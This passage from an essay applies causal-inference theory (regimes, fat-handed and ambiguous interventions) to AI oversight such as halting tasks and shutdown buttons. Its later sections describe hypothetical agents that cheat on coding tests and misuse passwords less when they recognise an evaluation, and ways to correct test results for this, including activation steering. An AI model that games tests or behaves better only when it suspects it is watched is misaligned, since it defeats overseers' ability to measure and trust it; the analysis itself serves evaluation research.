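Halting every task would therefore lead to harm in 3.6 per cent of tasks, and halting none would lead to harm in 11.6 per cent. The overseer can predict both results from her log, even though she has never tried either policy and her reasons for halting are closely related to the outcome.

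The correction works because hazard doesn't vary within the group of hazardous tasks, so it can't explain why the ones she halts turn out better, though something else might. If she missed a tenth of them because her phone rang, her misses are effectively random. But if she let those tasks through because they looked milder, severity is another shared cause of halting and harm. If, for example, 80 per cent of the hazardous tasks she halted would have led to harm if left to run, the log would look exactly the same, but halting nothing would lead to harm in 17 per cent of tasks instead of 11.6 per cent.

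If the log doesn't record hazard, we can learn very little from it about either policy. Nobody knows what would have happened to the other 7,400 tasks if she had halted them, so the harm rate from halting everything could be anywhere between 2 and 76 per cent.

### Regimes

*Decision-theoretic foundations for statistical causality* (Dawid, 2020) describes such cases by comparing regimes, which are different arrangements for deciding who gets a treatment. A regime indicator, F, shows which regime is in force. For the overseer, F = 1 means that every task is halted, F = 0 means that none is, and F = ∅ is the "idle" regime, in which she follows her own judgement. F plays the same part as the extra parent that Pearl added to his graphs, but Dawid doesn't give it a probability. F is a label for the situation under discussion, so the model doesn't need to explain how its value came about.

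What the analyst does have to justify is that certain relationships stay the same from one regime to another. The simplest assumption of this kind is

harm ⊥ F | halt

which means that once we know whether a task was halted, knowing the regime tells us nothing more about harm. This is false for the overseer, since harm follows 7.5 per cent of halts in the idle regime and 3.6 per cent when she halts everything. The corrected calculation relies on two weaker assumptions. One is that harm is independent of the regime given both the halt and the hazard. The other is that the share of hazardous tasks is the same in every regime, which could fail if the agent changed its behaviour in response to a new halting policy.

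Dawid also separates the intention to treat from the treatment. Suppose an engineer disconnects the halt button just after the overseer decides whether to halt each task. Harm would then follow 35.2 per cent of the tasks she meant to halt and 3.3 per cent of those she meant to leave alone. Her intentions would predict harm even though they had no effect on it. When intentions don't predict the outcome in this way, Dawid calls the assignment of treatments "ignorable", and a simple comparison of treated and untreated cases correctly estimates the treatment's effect.

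In ordinary records, the intended treatment and the treatment received are always the same, so no amount of such data can show whether the assignment was ignorable. According to Dawid, the most convincing reason to assume it was ignorable is knowing that a randomising device made the assignment.

The same distinction shows how well the overseer chooses which tasks to halt. Halting reduces the risk from 35.2 to 7.5 per cent for the tasks she picks, but would reduce it only from 3.3 to 2.2 per cent for the others.

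### Rules that respond to circumstances

A company is unlikely to halt every task or none. It would more plausibly adopt a rule, such as halting all hazardous tasks and no safe ones. Pearl gave a formula in 1994 for the effect of a rule X = g(Z), under which X responds to some other variable Z:

P(y | do(X = g(Z))) = Σ P(y | do(X = g(z)), z) P(z), summed over the values z of Z

The analyst calculates the effect of the action the rule prescribes in each circumstance, then averages these effects, weighted by how often each circumstance occurs. The rule about hazardous tasks would lead to harm in 0.2 × 0.10 + 0.8 × 0.02, or 3.6 per cent, of tasks. Halting every task would give the same rate, but the rule would interrupt only a fifth of them. The overseer's present practice leads to harm in 4.4 per cent.

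Correa and Bareinboim (2019), in *A Calculus for Stochastic Interventions*, developed general methods for rules of this kind. They write σ for the regime governing a variable and distinguish four types. The idle regime leaves the variable alone, and an atomic intervention fixes its value, as do(X = x) does. A conditional intervention makes the variable a function of other variables. A stochastic intervention gives it a new probability distribution, which may also depend on other variables. For instance, a more careful overseer might halt 95 per cent of hazardous tasks and 5 per cent of safe ones, which would reduce the harm rate to 4.0 per cent.

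A new rule can give a variable new parents. In one example, students choose after-hours tutoring if they feel motivated, and the school considers requiring it for students with low grades and offering it to nobody else. Tutoring would then depend on earlier grades and no longer on motivation. An analyst can graph an atomic intervention just by deleting arrows from the original graph, but the graph for this policy also needs a new arrow from earlier grades to tutoring.

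Correa and Bareinboim's calculus has three rules. The first lets the analyst drop an observation that is irrelevant to the outcome. The other two let her replace one regime with another without changing the probability she is calculating. One applies when she observes the variable that the regime governs, and the other when she does not. To use either, she has to check for d-separation in the graphs of both regimes. Correa and Bareinboim found that a well-known 1995 example by Pearl and James Robins reaches a wrong conclusion because it omits this check. Their own method assumes that the new regime doesn't create a causal loop.

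The results of a conditional rule are easy to misread. If the company halts exactly the hazardous tasks, harm will follow 10 per cent of halts and 2 per cent of other tasks, so halting will still look dangerous. The harm rate under the whole rule is a different quantity from the harm rate among the tasks it halts. *Scope-Restricted Backtracking Counterfactuals* (2026), which adopts Correa and Bareinboim's regimes, draws the same distinction. If the company instead flips a coin to decide each halt, the harm rate among halted tasks equals the rate from halting every task.

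Under a conditional rule, hazard is one of the causes of each halt, so no single halt is an intervention with respect to harm by Woodward's conditions. The change of rule can still be an intervention, depending on why the company made it. If the company changed the rule after a month with unusually many hazardous tasks, hazard would again confound a comparison of harm before and after the change.

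Overseers also make decisions in sequence, knowing the results of earlier ones. *Identifying Dynamic Sequential Plans* (2012) describes simple stability, a condition that Dawid and Vanessa Didelez proposed for this case. It requires that, given everything recorded so far, neither the next observation nor the final outcome depends on how the earlier actions came about. When this holds, an analyst can use records from one series of decisions to predict the results of another.

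### When the model includes everything

Remote common causes of a coin toss and the outcome are harmless as long as they create no detectable connection between the two. A strict reading of M3 would disqualify even a coin toss if the early universe influenced everything that followed, since it would have influenced both the coin and the outcome. Pearl requires less when he explains why randomised trials work. He assumes only that nothing measurable at the macroscopic level, including the patient's background, affects the coin that decides the treatment.

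Pearl's remark about the whole universe comes from his answer to Bertrand Russell's 1913 argument that the advanced sciences have no use for the word "cause". The laws of physics work in both directions, but causation runs only from cause to effect. The equation f = ma can be rearranged to give any of its three quantities from the other two, yet people say that force causes acceleration, not that acceleration causes force.

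Pearl replies that "A causes B" and "B causes A" describe two different models, one with the equation for A removed and one with the equation for B removed. He imagines Russell asking how there can be two models when there is only one world. Pearl concedes the point for a model of the entire universe, where "causality disappears because interventions disappear" and nothing separates the manipulator from what it manipulates. But scientists almost always study only a piece of the universe and treat the rest as background, from which interventions can come.

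He illustrates this with a drawing by Descartes of a hand and an eye. Taken as a whole, the system is a collection of particles obeying symmetrical equations. If a scientist picks out the part containing the object, the hand's movement causes a ray of light to change its angle, but if she picks out the part containing the brain, the ray causes the hand to move.

An analyst of AI oversight has a similar choice. She can draw the boundary around the agent, in which case the overseer's halt causes the agent to stop, or around the overseer, in which case the agent's conduct causes the halt. Both claims can be true because they describe different steps in the same sequence of events.

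Woodward (2007), in *Causation With a Human Face*, considers how everyday causal claims relate to physics. Alexander Reutlinger, in *Can Interventionists be Neo-Russellians?*, attributes what he calls the open systems argument to Woodward, Christopher Hitchcock and others. The argument starts from the interventionist theory of causation, on which X causes Y if some possible intervention on X would change Y. If that theory is true, the argument goes, causal claims are true or false only of open systems, which something in their surroundings could affect, and are neither true nor false of a closed system such as the universe.

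This would explain why economists and biologists talk about causes although fundamental physics may not need them. It would also answer the sceptic's objection, because a company that runs an AI agent is an open system even if the universe is closed.

Reutlinger rejects the argument. One of his objections is that it begs the question, because an open system is one that outside causes can affect, so the idea of openness already presupposes causation. This is a serious problem for a philosopher who wants to explain how causation can exist in a world whose basic laws don't include it. It matters less to an engineer who already accepts that pressing a button has effects.

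Reutlinger also thinks that Pearl's remark is more plausible as a point about method. An experimenter probably has to be separate from what she experiments on, but it doesn't follow that causal statements are meaningless where no such experimenter exists.

### The circularity objection

Woodward's conditions raise a similar worry because each of them refers to causes and effects. Defining causes in terms of interventions and interventions in terms of causes seems to explain neither.

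Menzies and Price faced a version of this objection, since bringing something about is already a kind of causing. They replied that people learn what it is to bring something about by doing it, before they have any general concept of causation. Similarly, a child learns what it is for something to look red when someone shows her red things.

Menzies and Price's theory also has to account for causes that nobody can control, such as the movements of continental plates that led to the 1989 San Francisco earthquake. They appeal to the plates' resemblance to models that seismologists can manipulate. But small models often leave out processes that matter at full scale, so the resemblance has to be between causal processes, which makes the explanation circular again.

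In *Causation, Intervention and Agency*, Price (2014) still defends the reply about learning, but would now give up trying to define causation. He prefers to explain why creatures in our situation, who have to act, came to think in causal terms. An anthropologist can use causal language to describe what these creatures do without being circular, provided the creatures could do it before they had such language.

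Woodward accepts that his account doesn't reduce causation to anything else, but denies that this makes it useless. To establish that I is an intervention on X with respect to Y, an investigator needs to know how I is related to X and Y and what caused I, but not whether X affects Y. For example, a company that halts tasks according to a coin toss has to know that the coin can't affect harm except through halting, but it can run the test without knowing whether halting prevents harm.

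Woodward's account also allows omissions to be causes. If a gardener fails to water a plant and it dies, her failure caused the death, because the plant would have lived if she had watered it. Likewise, an overseer who does nothing during a hazardous task can be a cause of the harm that follows. Rival theories that require a continuous physical process between cause and effect don't count omissions as causes.

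Unlike Woodward, Strandin (2020) considers the circularity in Woodward's account fatal to it as a definition of causation. *Taking Control* argues that part of the account still succeeds as a theory of intervention, because it supports sound inferences about causes from what happens when people manipulate things. That is enough for incentive analysis, because the analyst starts from a causal diagram and has to defend its arrows, but doesn't have to say what causation is.

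### Settings and possible interventions

The sceptic assumes, without saying so, that a claim is empty if nobody can make the intervention it refers to. This assumption depends on what "can" means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes two notions of intervention. A setting intervention is Pearl's surgery on equations, which ignores how anyone would bring the change about. A possibility-constrained intervention must be possible in some further sense. For Woodward, this means roughly that we can describe it coherently and have a well-founded theory of what would follow.

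Woodward's test for whether an intervention is possible is still lenient, since an intervention can pass it without being physically possible. The moon's gravity causes the tides, but there may be no physically possible way to change its pull on the sea and nothing else. A massive body brought in to move the moon, for example, would also affect the tides directly. But Newtonian theory predicts how the tides would behave if the moon's pull were different, so Woodward counts the intervention as possible.

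The two notions give different results for unusual variables, such as whether an animal is a kitten or a lizard. A modeller can write an equation in which this variable determines whether the animal is warm-blooded. If an intervention only has to set a variable in the model, being a kitten counts as a cause, because setting the variable to "kitten" makes the animal warm-blooded. Being a kitten does not count as a cause under the possibility-constrained notion, because nobody has a coherent idea of what it would be to turn a particular lizard into a kitten.

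Some statisticians have raised the same doubt about race, which matters for the claim that the university's grade predictor can have a response incentive on race. On the setting notion, the modeller changes the variable for race and follows the arrows to the prediction. On the possibility-constrained notion, she must first specify what the change would be. Changing the name on the application form could lead to a different prediction than changing the neighbourhood where the applicant grew up. The diagram fits the change of neighbourhood better, since race affects the prediction there only through the applicant's school.

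Reutlinger (2012), in *Getting Rid of Interventions*, argues that possible interventions are an unnecessary complication in Woodward's theory, which requires them only to be logically possible. In his view, such interventions contribute nothing to the meaning of a causal statement, so Woodward's theory becomes an ordinary theory of what would happen if things were different. Reutlinger adds that if Woodward insists interventions are indispensable, the theory gives wrong answers about what would happen.

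He also applies this weak requirement to the closed universe. Suppose that nothing exists outside a universe that obeys Newton's laws. It is still logically possible for another particle to arrive from outside and change the velocity of one inside, and the laws determine what would happen next. If logical possibility is enough, interventions are possible even when the system is the whole universe.

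But Reutlinger doesn't conclude that the whole universe therefore contains causes and effects. Newton's laws apply backwards as well as forwards in time. If we suppose that a later state had been different and hold fixed everything after it, the laws imply that earlier states would have been different too. So supposing a change doesn't show which state is the cause. A causal influence diagram avoids this difficulty because its arrows specify the direction of causation, but the analyst has to have drawn them correctly.

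In reply, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Additional Recent Criticisms of the Interventionist Account* considers replacing interventions with small "miracles" that simply change X. The two approaches would still give different results in cases like the kitten. It is also unclear how anyone would know where to insert the miracles without already having some causal information.

### What the incentive definitions need

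The incentive definitions require only setting interventions. A response incentive compares the agent's decisions with and without the change to X under the same background conditions. Because these conditions stay the same, the comparison excludes anything that would normally lead to the change in X or accompany it, so M3 can't fail within the model. The nested counterfactual behind an instrumental control incentive works the same way.

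Value of control requires a more general way of setting X, because it involves changing the rule for X. In Correa and Bareinboim's terms, this is a conditional or stochastic intervention, and so is the agent's own policy. The analyst finds the optimal policy by comparing regimes for the decision node, which doesn't require the agent's eventual policy to be uncaused.

Incentive claims therefore have content even when nobody could carry out the intervention. But the setting notion is too permissive to rule out badly chosen variables. Everitt and colleagues note that Heckerman and Shachter criticised Pearl's interventions because their meaning is sometimes unclear, and preferred decision nodes that represent specific interventions. For a claim about a user's opinions, these might include showing her an advertisement or having a friend talk to her. If the two produce the same opinion but different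 numbers of clicks, the analyst hasn't specified what it means to set the user's opinion.

An engineer needs Woodward's conditions when she tests an incentive claim on a real system. Suppose she wants to know whether an agent responds to its shutdown button, and looks through the records of past presses. Overseers may have pressed the button mostly when the agent was already behaving oddly, in which case the earlier trouble could explain its later behaviour. She could instead press the button at random on one task in a thousand. Those presses would meet M3, but she would still have to check that the button does nothing else that could affect the agent's behaviour.

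## Interventions that change more than their target

An engineer who presses a shutdown button at random can still misread the result if the button also clears the agent's memory. The agent's later behaviour could then be due to the stop signal or to the lost memory. A manipulation is fat-handed if it changes the outcome by a route that doesn't pass through the variable the experimenter meant to change. It fails Woodward's requirement that any change in the effect come about "through" the supposed cause.

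The placebo effect is a familiar example. Giving a patient a pill puts a drug in her blood and also leads her to expect to get better, and the expectation may help. Suppose 30 per cent of patients recover with no pill, 45 per cent with a sugar pill and 60 per cent with the real drug. A trial that compares the drug with no pill shows a gain of 30 points, half of which comes from expectation. If the comparison group takes sugar pills instead, expectation raises recovery equally in both groups, so the difference between them is the 15 points due to the drug. This works only if the patients can't tell which pill they have.

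In *The Similarity of Causal Inference in Experimental and Non-Experimental Studies*, Scheines distinguishes fat-handedness from two other faults, including one he calls treatment bias. He draws the intervention as a node I with an arrow into its target, X. A fat-handed intervention has a second arrow out of I, which starts a path to the outcome, Y, that bypasses X. In treatment bias, the problem is in what causes I. This is a form of confounding, and it affected the overseer who mostly halted hazardous tasks. Tossing a coin to decide when to press the button removes treatment bias, but a button that also clears the memory is still fat-handed.

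The remaining fault is that the intervention I may not fully control X, so X still responds to its usual causes. Such an intervention is called soft, and it can still support a causal inference. Suppose a reminder, added at random to an agent's instructions, raises the share of tasks on which the agent checks its work by 20 percentage points and lowers its error rate by 5 points. If the effects are linear, each extra point of checking removes a quarter of a point of error, even if some hidden feature of the tasks influences both checking and errors. But this calculation is wrong if the reminder also makes the agent work more slowly and so more accurately, because the slower work then accounts for some of the 5-point drop.

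A fat-handed intervention can still be informative if its second route to the outcome passes through a variable the experimenter has measured, because she can then compare cases where that variable has the same value. For the shutdown button, she would compare presses that left the memory intact with unpressed cases, which is possible only if some presses leave it intact. Scheines considers the problem fatal if the intervention affects the outcome directly.

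### Total cholesterol

Sometimes an experimenter changes only what she meant to change and still can't predict the result. Spirtes and Scheines, in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, imagine researchers who find that high cholesterol goes with heart disease and recommend diets that lower it. The researchers don't know that there are two kinds of cholesterol. LDL promotes heart disease, HDL prevents it, and total cholesterol is simply the two combined. The example has these numbers:

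| HDL | LDL | Total cholesterol | Share of people | Risk of heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | 48% | 40% |
| High | Low | Medium | 12% | 10% |
| Low | High | Medium | 32% | 80% |
| High | High | High | 8% | 30% |

About 48 per cent of these people have heart disease. A doctor who sets a patient's total cholesterol to medium will bring the risk to 10 per cent if she does it with high HDL, and to 80 per cent if she does it with high LDL. Among untreated people with medium cholesterol, about 61 per cent have heart disease. That figure would mislead her, because it depends on how common each combination of HDL and LDL is, and neither treatment would produce it.

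Spirtes and Scheines call a manipulation ambiguous if the value it gives its target doesn't determine the values of the underlying causes. A manipulation can be ambiguous without being fat-handed. Even if the doctor's drug affects the heart only through cholesterol, its effect is unpredictable because "medium" cholesterol covers two different conditions.

A randomised trial wouldn't reveal the ambiguity. If every patient takes the same drug, the trial may give 10 per cent, and nothing in the result would show that another drug would have given 80. Spirtes and Scheines consider it more honest to report both figures, to average them weighted by a prior probability for each way of reaching the target, or to answer "can't tell".

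A manipulation can be ambiguous for one outcome and not for another. In a second version of the example, both ways of reaching medium cholesterol give a 30 per cent risk of heart disease, so the doctor can predict the effect on heart disease without knowing about HDL and LDL. But HDL also causes a different disease, whose rate is 20 per cent when HDL is low and 90 per cent when it is high. The effect of medium cholesterol on that disease depends on which way the doctor uses.

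Ignoring ambiguity can also lead to wrong conclusions. In the example, LDL causes a third disease. This disease is unrelated to the one that HDL causes, but both diseases are associated with total cholesterol. Under the usual rules for inferring causes from data, this pattern implies that changing total cholesterol would affect neither disease. Yet a drug that raises total cholesterol by raising HDL would increase the rate of the disease that HDL causes from 20 to 90 per cent. An algorithm that allows for ambiguous manipulations returns "can't tell" in this case.

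### Baumgartner's exclusion argument

HDL and LDL can vary separately, so a doctor who knows about them can at least choose which to change. Nobody has that choice with a property that can't change unless its physical basis changes too. Philosophers say that such a property supervenes on its basis. Baumgartner, in *Rendering Interventionism and Non-Reductive Physicalism Compatible*, argues that Woodward's original theory gives such properties no influence on the effects of their own basis. His example has a decision, the brain process on which it supervenes, and the action that follows:

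1. Any change in the decision comes with a change in the brain process.
2. The brain process causes the action by a physical route that doesn't include the decision.
3. An intervention on the decision must be independent of every cause of the action that lies on a route avoiding the decision.
4. Therefore no manipulation of the decision is an intervention on it with respect to the action.
5. X causes Y only if some possible intervention on X would change Y.
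6. Therefore the decision does not cause the action.

The third premise comes from Woodward's conditions on interventions, and the fifth from his account of causation. Nothing in the argument is specific to minds, so if it works, it applies equally to an AI agent's goal, assuming that the goal supervenes on the numbers stored in the agent's network.

Baumgartner shows that the standard becomes far too weak if an analyst avoids this problem by leaving the brain process out of the model and requiring interventions to be independent only of the causes that remain. For instance, the overseer's manager could delete hazard from his graph, and the overseer's halts would then count as interventions that cause harm.

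Woodward (2011), in *Interventionism and Causal Exclusion*, replied that exclusion arguments hold the wrong things fixed. For example, nobody can test the effect of total cholesterol by changing it while keeping both HDL and LDL constant, because that is impossible. He therefore amended his conditions for an intervention. An intervention may now affect the outcome by a route that bypasses the target, if the route goes through something that the target supervenes on or is defined by. The intervention may also be correlated with causes on such a route. All other rival causes still count as confounders. Woodward (2022), in *Modeling Interventions in Multi-level Causal Systems*, describes the result as a single intervention that changes the upper-level property and simultaneously changes its physical basis to match.

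Weslake (2024), in *Exclusion Excluded*, reaches a similar result by letting variables share a model only if they can be set independently, in every combination. A decision and the brain process that necessitates it don't meet this condition, so no model contains both. Weslake then requires an intervention to be free of rival routes only in models that contain the intervention, its target and the outcome. Hazard can vary separately from halting, so it can appear in such a model, and the manager can't remove the confounding by leaving hazard out of his own model.

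Baumgartner doubts that the comparison with cholesterol resolves the problem. Total cholesterol is just HDL and LDL together, so it has no separate effects that an experimenter could confuse with theirs. But the philosophers he is answering hold that a decision is more than a brain process. If they are right, the decision and the brain process are distinct potential causes that always change together, and an experimenter would normally want to hold one of them fixed.

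Baumgartner compares a model in which the decision and the brain process both cause the action with one in which only the brain process does. Only an experiment that changed the decision without changing the brain process could distinguish the models, and such an experiment is impossible. Woodward's amended theory always favours the first model, so in Baumgartner's view it does so by stipulation, not because of evidence. According to Baumgartner, Woodward holds that the two models describe the same causal structure because they predict the same result for every possible manipulation.

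This disagreement should matter little to someone who studies AI agents, provided she takes an agent's goal to be a feature of its network rather than something extra. Her case is then like that of total cholesterol, where both philosophers agree that the experimenter should let the underlying variables change. She still has to deal with the ambiguity.

### Parts and side effects

When two things always change together, one may be part of the other, or they may be separate effects of the same intervention. The philosopher Carl Craver proposed that a component belongs to the mechanism behind a behaviour if experimenters can change the behaviour by changing the component, and the component by changing the behaviour. Baumgartner and Gebharter, in *Constitutive relevance, mutual manipulability, and fat-handedness*, illustrate this test with the mimosa, a plant whose leaves fold when touched.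 Touching the plant makes certain cells release potassium ions, lose pressure and collapse, and blocking the potassium channels affects the folding.

Such experiments look just like the ones that reveal causes, but many philosophers deny that a whole can cause changes in its own parts. Felipe Romero, in *Why there isn’t inter-level causation in mechanisms* (2015), resolves this conflict by treating the experiments as fat-handed interventions. On this view, the touch changes both the folding and the cells, and the folding doesn't act on the cells.

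But a touch could change both the folding and the cells even if the cells were not part of the folding. Baumgartner and Gebharter therefore add another test, in which experimenters look for a way to make the leaves fold without affecting the cells. If every cause of folding that they find also changes the cells, the best explanation is that the processes in the cells make up the folding. If the two were separate effects of a common cause, experimenters who tried enough other causes would be expected to find one that made the leaves fold without changing the cells. The conclusion remains provisional, because experimenters could still find such a cause later.

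In the blog post *A Note on Constitutive Relevance in Mechanisms*, Gualtiero Piccinini objected to a later version of this proposal, which describes the intervention as reaching the whole and the part by separate causal paths. He pointed out that someone who pushes a shopping cart pushes the groceries in it with the same push. A commenter replied that the number of paths isn't important, because the argument needs only an intervention that necessarily changes both variables when neither causes the other.

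### Changing only an agent's goal

People who analyze incentives often ask what an agent would do if it had a different goal. The answer is clearest when "goal" means the training objective. A designer can replace clicks with reader satisfaction in the recommender's reward, then train the system again with the same data and random seed. The new system will have different weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the network responds to each input, and probably a different policy. The new objective causes both changes, so they don't make the intervention fat-handed.

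A trained agent's own goal is harder to isolate. The weights and the method of choosing among outputs together determine the policy, so an engineer can't change the policy without changing at least one of them. Some changes to the weights, however, leave the policy the same. For example, swapping two units in the same layer of a simple network, along with all their connections, doesn't change any output.

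How an agent's goal relates to its weights and policy depends on how the goal is defined. Some analysts define it as whatever objective best explains the agent's behaviour. The goal is then a summary of the policy, so it cannot change while the policy stays fixed, just as a class's average height cannot change while every pupil stays the same height. Others mean some internal feature of the network that guides its choices. Changing that feature could in principle change the policy, but an engineer would have to alter some weights to do so.

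Woodward's amended conditions allow an intervention on an agent's goal to change its weights too. But many different sets of weights could give an agent the same goal, and the resulting agents might differ in what they know or how cautious they are. "Give the agent this goal" is therefore ambiguous in the same way as "set total cholesterol to medium".

Attempts to change a goal can also have side effects. Suppose a coding agent cheats on 20 per cent of its tasks by writing code that passes the tests without doing the job. Engineers train it further to care about correct code, but the training only makes it refuse 30 per cent of its tasks, more or less at random. It still cheats on 20 per cent of the tasks it attempts, but because it attempts fewer, it cheats on only 14 per cent of all tasks, which looks like progress. The engineers can discover that the agent cheats as often as before by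 looking only at attempted tasks. That comparison would also mislead them, though, if the agent mostly refused the tasks on which it would have cheated.

For a trained agent, "change only the goal" can at most mean changing the weights so that the agent pursues something else while its knowledge, skills and observations stay the same. Whether this is possible depends on how far goals and knowledge can vary separately in that network. If they can't, the analyst should specify how to change the goal, or report the range of behaviour that different methods produce.

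Some goals also depend on facts outside the network. For example, an assistant might aim to please whoever owns the account. If the account is sold, its goal changes to pleasing the new owner, but it acts as before until it learns of the sale. In a model that holds the weights fixed, the change in goal therefore has no effect on the assistant's next action. In a model that holds ownership fixed, the goal can change only if the weights do, and then it may well affect the action. Weslake analyses mental properties with this structure and points out that a variable can be a cause in one model but not in another. A claim about the effects of such a goal therefore has to specify what the model holds fixed.

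### Tests that the agent recognises

A behavioural test is also an intervention. Testers who want to know whether an agent would misuse a password might leave one where the agent will find it. They mean to give the agent an opportunity, but the staged scene may also make it believe it is being tested.

Suppose the agent misuses the password in 10 per cent of the cases it thinks are real and 1 per cent of those it thinks are tests. If it recognises 80 per cent of tests, the testers will measure a misuse rate of

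0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.028

In real use, the agent mistakes 5 per cent of cases for tests, so the true rate is

0.95 × 0.10 + 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0955

The test shows a misuse rate of 2.8 per cent, but the agent actually misuses passwords 9.55 per cent of the time. The gap remains even if the testers choose their cases at random and the test password is exactly as tempting as a real one.

The gap of 6.75 points is the product of two differences. The agent believes it is being tested in 80 per cent of tests and 5 per cent of real cases, a difference of 75 points, and this belief changes its misuse rate by 9 points. If either difference were zero, the test would be accurate, so even a very suspicious agent would cause no error of this kind if it suspected a test equally often in evaluations and in real use.

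To estimate how far tests understate an agent's misbehaviour, testers need to know how often the agent suspects it is being tested, both in tests and in real use, and how much that suspicion changes what it does. Counting how often it voices suspicion during tests is not enough, partly because an agent may mention that a case could be a test without believing that it is one.

The remedy used in drug trials, giving everyone a pill so that both groups have the same expectations, doesn't work here. If testers made every case look like a test, the agent's beliefs would also be the same throughout, but its misuse rate would be 1 per cent, which isn't the rate they want to measure.

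More tests of the same kind wouldn't expose the error either. Halpern, Piermont and Vierø (2026), in *Unintended Consequences*, compare two cases in which people act on a mistaken causal model. In one, a governor in colonial India pays a bounty for dead cobras, so local people start breeding them. Some escape, and the growing number of cobras shows the governor that he was wrong. In the other, an imaginary tribe performs a ritual before dawn, believing that the sun wouldn't rise otherwise. They have never missed a day, so every sunrise fits their belief. Halpern and colleagues call this a steady state, in which the actions that are best given people's beliefs produce only evidence that those beliefs can explain. Testers who never examine real use could be in the same position, because they would keep measuring a rate of 2.8 per cent.

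### Correcting the test result

If the testers can tell which tests the agent recognised, they can model the second route. They calculate the misuse rate separately for recognised tests (1 per cent) and unrecognised tests (10 per cent), then weight the two rates by how often the agent suspects a test in real use. This gives the true rate of 9.55 per cent. This is Scheines's remedy for a fat-handed intervention whose second route runs through a measured variable.

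The remedy needs a good measure of the agent's beliefs, and the agent's written output may not provide it. Suppose the agent mentions its suspicion only half the time. Out of 100 tests, it voices suspicion in 40, recognises another 40 as tests without saying so, and takes the other 20 to be real. Misuse in the 60 tests without voiced suspicion averages 4 per cent. Testers who rely on what the agent writes would estimate a misuse rate of about 3.9 per cent in real use, which is still less than half the true figure.

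The testers could instead vary the manipulation. They might build three sets of tests that differ in realism, so that the agent recognises 80 per cent of the first set, 50 per cent of the second and 20 per cent of the third. The misuse rates would be 2.8, 5.5 and 8.2 per cent. Extending the straight line through these results gives a misuse rate of 9.55 per cent where the agent recognises 5 per cent of cases. The testers need to know the recognition rates, but not which individual tests the agent recognised. They also have to make sure that realism changes nothing else. If the more realistic tests also offer more valuable passwords, some of the increase in misuse will be due to temptation. Varying the manipulation would also help with cholesterol, since a trial of several drugs could show that drugs producing the same total cholesterol have different effects on the heart.

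When neither approach is possible, the testers can still bound the side effect. If they know the two recognition rates and assume only that the agent is no more likely to misuse a password when it suspects a test, the misuse rate in real use lies between 2.8 and 13.3 per cent. The lower figure applies if the agent's belief makes no difference. The higher one, which a safety argument should use, applies if all the misuse they saw came from the fifth of tests that the agent didn't recognise, which would make its misuse rate 14 per cent in cases it thinks are real.

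These bounds get wider as the agent gets better at recognising tests. If the same agent recognised 95 per cent of them, the measured misuse rate would fall to 1.45 per cent, while the upper bound for real use would rise to about 28 per cent. The agent would look safer although its behaviour in real use hadn't changed, and the test would say less about that behaviour. (An agent that knew in advance how testers would examine it could also adapt its whole policy, which is a separate problem.)

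### Editing a network's activations

Engineers can also try to remove the suspicion directly by changing a model's activations while it runs. Activations are the numbers a network computes between receiving an input and producing an output. In *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act Like They Are Deployed* (2025), Tim Hua and colleagues trained a model to write code in a different style when it detected an evaluation, then added a fixed set of numbers to its activations. The edited model wrote code as it would in deployment, even when its input contained a cue that it was in a test.

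An edit of this kind may be fat-handed, making the agent less cautious in general as well as less suspicious. Engineers would then overestimate how often the agent misuses passwords. They can check for this by applying the same edit in cases the agent already believes are real. There is little suspicion to remove there, so if misuse rises from 10 to 13 per cent, the extra 3 points probably come from a side effect.

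Edits can also push a network into states it never normally enters. Consider two units, A and B, that are both 0 when the network classifies a case as real and both 1 when it classifies the case as a test. A later unit computes A + 5 × |A − B|. In ordinary use A and B are always equal, so the later unit outputs only 0 or 1. An engineer who wants to measure the effect of the test classification might set A to 1 in a case the network classifies as real and leave B at 0. The later unit then outputs 6.

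This edit is a surgical intervention on A, and it correctly shows what the network does when A is 1 and B is 0. But suspicion consists of A and B both being 1, in which case the later unit gives 1. The engineer has changed part of the physical basis of a belief, but the resulting state doesn't normally count as either having the belief or lacking it. Armstrong and Gorman's matchmaking system had a similar problem, because its designer asked about a combination of knowledge and preferences that no player had.

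*Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, also from 2025, by Satchel Grant and colleagues, shows that common ways of editing activations often move networks away from their usual states. Some of these departures are harmless because they make no difference to later computation. Others activate normally dormant pathways, as in the example with A and B. To make the second kind less likely, the researchers adjusted their interventions to keep the edited activations closer to natural ones.

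The engineer could similarly copy the values of both A and B from a case that the network recognised as a test. The later unit would then correctly give 1. In a large network, however, the copied activations may also carry other information about that case, such as its subject or the language of the prompt, so avoiding an unnatural state can make the edit more fat-handed. Copying from several unrelated tests would help the engineer detect this, because side effects that come from the details of one test should vary between copies.

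## Whether the agent can anticipate the intervention

Suppose a company trains a coding agent and later starts checking one task in ten for cheating. If the agent learns nothing about the checks, they don't change its policy. If the company checks tasks during training and penalises the cheating it finds, training will probably produce a different policy. An intervention is anticipated if the agent can adapt its policy to it, and unanticipated if it comes after the agent has settled on a policy. Researchers call these "pre-policy" and "post-policy" interventions.

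An agent can react to an intervention it didn't anticipate. If it notices a checker opening its files, it may stop cheating on that task, because its policy already covers what to do when someone is watching. Response incentives concern this kind of reaction, whereas anticipation concerns whether the policy itself would have been different. An ordinary causal influence diagram can't represent a change in the policy, because the policy isn't one of its nodes.

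### A node for every rule

Hammond and colleagues add the missing nodes in what they call a mechanised graph. Their main example is a job market, based on a 1973 model by the economist Michael Spence. A worker is either hard-working or lazy, and decides whether to go to university. A firm then decides whether to hire her, using an automated system whose only information about her is whether she has a degree. Getting the job adds 5 to the worker's payoff, and studying subtracts 1 if she is hard-working or 2 if she is lazy. The firm gains 3 by hiring a hard-working worker, loses 2 by hiring a lazy one, loses 1 by rejecting a hard-working one, and neither gains nor loses by rejecting a lazy one.

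To build the mechanised graph, the analyst first gives every variable an extra parent, which represents the rule that determines the variable's value. For the worker's temperament, this parent is the share of hard workers in the population. For the two payoffs, the extra parents contain the numbers above, and for the two decisions, they are the worker's policy and the firm's policy.

The analyst then draws an arrow into each policy node from every rule that matters to that policy. A rule matters if changing it alone can change which policies are best. If q is the chance that an applicant is hard-working, the firm expects 3q − 2(1 − q) from hiring her and −q from rejecting her, so it should hire whenever q is above a third. That chance depends on how many workers are hard-working and on which of them go to university. Arrows therefore run into the firm's policy from the share of hard workers,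 the worker's policy and the firm's own payoffs. The worker's policy depends on her payoffs and on how the firm treats graduates. The firm's payoffs matter to her only because they affect the firm's policy, so the analyst draws no arrow from them to her policy.

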